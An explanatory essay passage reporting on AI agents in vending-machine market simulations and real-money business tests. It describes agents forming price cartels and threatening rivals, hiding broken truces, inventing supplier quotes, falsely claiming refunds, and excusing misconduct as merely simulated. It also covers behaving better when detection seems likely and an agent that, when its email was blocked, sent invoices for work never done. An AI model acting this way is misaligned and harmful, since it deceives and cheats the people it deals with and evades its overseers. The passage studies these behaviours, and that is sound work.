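The reassuring argument predicts this kind of cheating. Suppose 300 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest. Three sellers at $2.15 would each make $65 a day, while a seller at $2.14 would take every customer and make $192. If the others then cut their prices to cost, nobody earns anything from that point on. The cheat therefore earns more only if the agreement would otherwise have lasted less than three days. Cartels among agents that expect to meet again can be more stable than that one was.

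Some agents did enforce their agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 joined a price agreement, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreement. Calvano's programs had learned to punish each other in much the same way. According to Claude World, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had recruited all three rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for most items and $3.00 for water.

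Opus 5 broke 11 truces, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that after abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week, while Kimi K3 kept its prices up and both competitors undercut it. Detection took time even though a rival's price is about the easiest thing to observe in a market.

A few agents went further and tried to control what a rival could sell. Andon Labs found that some Claude models before Opus 4.8 had used their control of a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 5 set up a wholesale business unprompted and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. These offers work like the exclusive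 contracts that an incumbent uses to keep out an entrant, and the agents came up with them when told only to make money.

### What they did to suppliers and customers

Suppliers were easier to deceive, because they could not see what an agent had paid elsewhere. Opus 4.6 got 40% off by telling one supplier that it bought from them exclusively, at more than 500 units a month, when it was also ordering from competitors. Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier matched it. Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that on another occasion the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model could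 see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

Some agents withheld refunds from customers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer it had processed a refund. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, and in one of them it reasoned that it faced no clear penalty for ignoring complaints. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, paid $655 in refunds and still won.

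Competition between the agents did little to help either group. A supplier who could check with another supplier would have caught the false quotes, but a rival vending agent had no reason to expose them.

### Newer models differ, in both directions

Andon Labs' reports from 2026 do not show steady improvement or steady decline.

| Model | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined agreements, less often than earlier Claude models | No deception of suppliers found |
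| Claude Fable 5 | Started every agreement in its Arena runs | Lied to a supplier about a rival quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected it about thirty times | Invented quotes, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted | Quoted real prices |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
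| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |

Price fixing stopped with Anthropic's newest model in the table, while lying to suppliers started with OpenAI's. Some of these comparisons use few runs. In separate simulations, for instance, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude.

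High profits did not require bad conduct. GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, averaged $15,515 when running a machine alone, the highest score on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie to suppliers, ranked second with $14,428, ahead of Opus 5 with $11,182. In the September Arena games, where no agents colluded, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 and the other two about $8,000 each. GPT-6 Sol won clearly but came nowhere near dominating. However, the agents all started with the same resources, so the test itself provided the comparable power that the argument requires.

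The models' reasons for declining to collude differ too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused on ethical grounds. Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse mostly when it thought it might be penalised in the simulation. Fable 5 would lie and fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that an observer could easily detect, rather than those that do the most harm. If so, better detection would mainly improve the behaviour that people can see.

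### Agents that share and trade

Agents can also cooperate in ways that hurt nobody. In a 2024 experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five language-model agents shared a simulated lake that held at most 100 tons of fish. Whatever they left doubled each month, up to that limit. If each agent took 10 tons, the remaining 50 would grow back to 100, and they could fish forever. If each took 15, the lake would have only 50 tons the next month, too little for the same catch again. Most models overfished, and even the best kept the fish from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did.

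Conversation helped agents preserve a fishery, and it also helped the vending agents form cartels. Drexler's limits on what agents may tell one another would hinder both kinds of cooperation.

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which agents for customers bought from agents for businesses. With perfect search, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers. But they strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A business could exploit this without colluding with anyone.

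### Simulated profits and real money

The vending agents often suspected they were in a simulation, and some used this as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Such an agent might treat real customers properly, but TechFeed reports Petersson's reply that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from real business. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic published tests in which Opus 5 deceived people less often than the company's other recent models. Both findings could be true, since Anthropic used standard audits and Andon Labs used a long contest for money.

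The instructions also encouraged misconduct by rewarding only profit, and messages to the management address had no effect. TechRepublic cites another benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. The vending results are therefore better evidence of what agents do when nobody sets or enforces limits than of what they do in a well-run company.

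Tests with real money suggest that some of the behaviour carries over. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents spent the majority of the time asleep. (Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once.)

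Qwen's switch is a small example of an agent getting around a limit. No rival agent stopped Qwen, and the email providers only redirected it.

In a larger test that ended on 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page, they made 12 sales in total and lost about $2,700. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

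Agents that perform this poorly are not about to corner a real market by themselves. Even in the simulation, the best score is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI. But scores are rising fast, with the best Grok model going from $35 to $10,537 in three further releases. A firm that already owns scarce inputs could also give an agent a much stronger starting position than $500 and a vending machine.

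The experiments provide the least evidence about that case. The vending agents could order from several suppliers, so a rival that refused a wholesale deal could buy elsewhere. A better test would fix the supply of something all the agents needed, let them buy more than they could use, and measure how often they did so when the only benefit was a weaker rival. Running it with and without a working regulator would also show whether the other agents report a hoarder, fight it or ask to join it.
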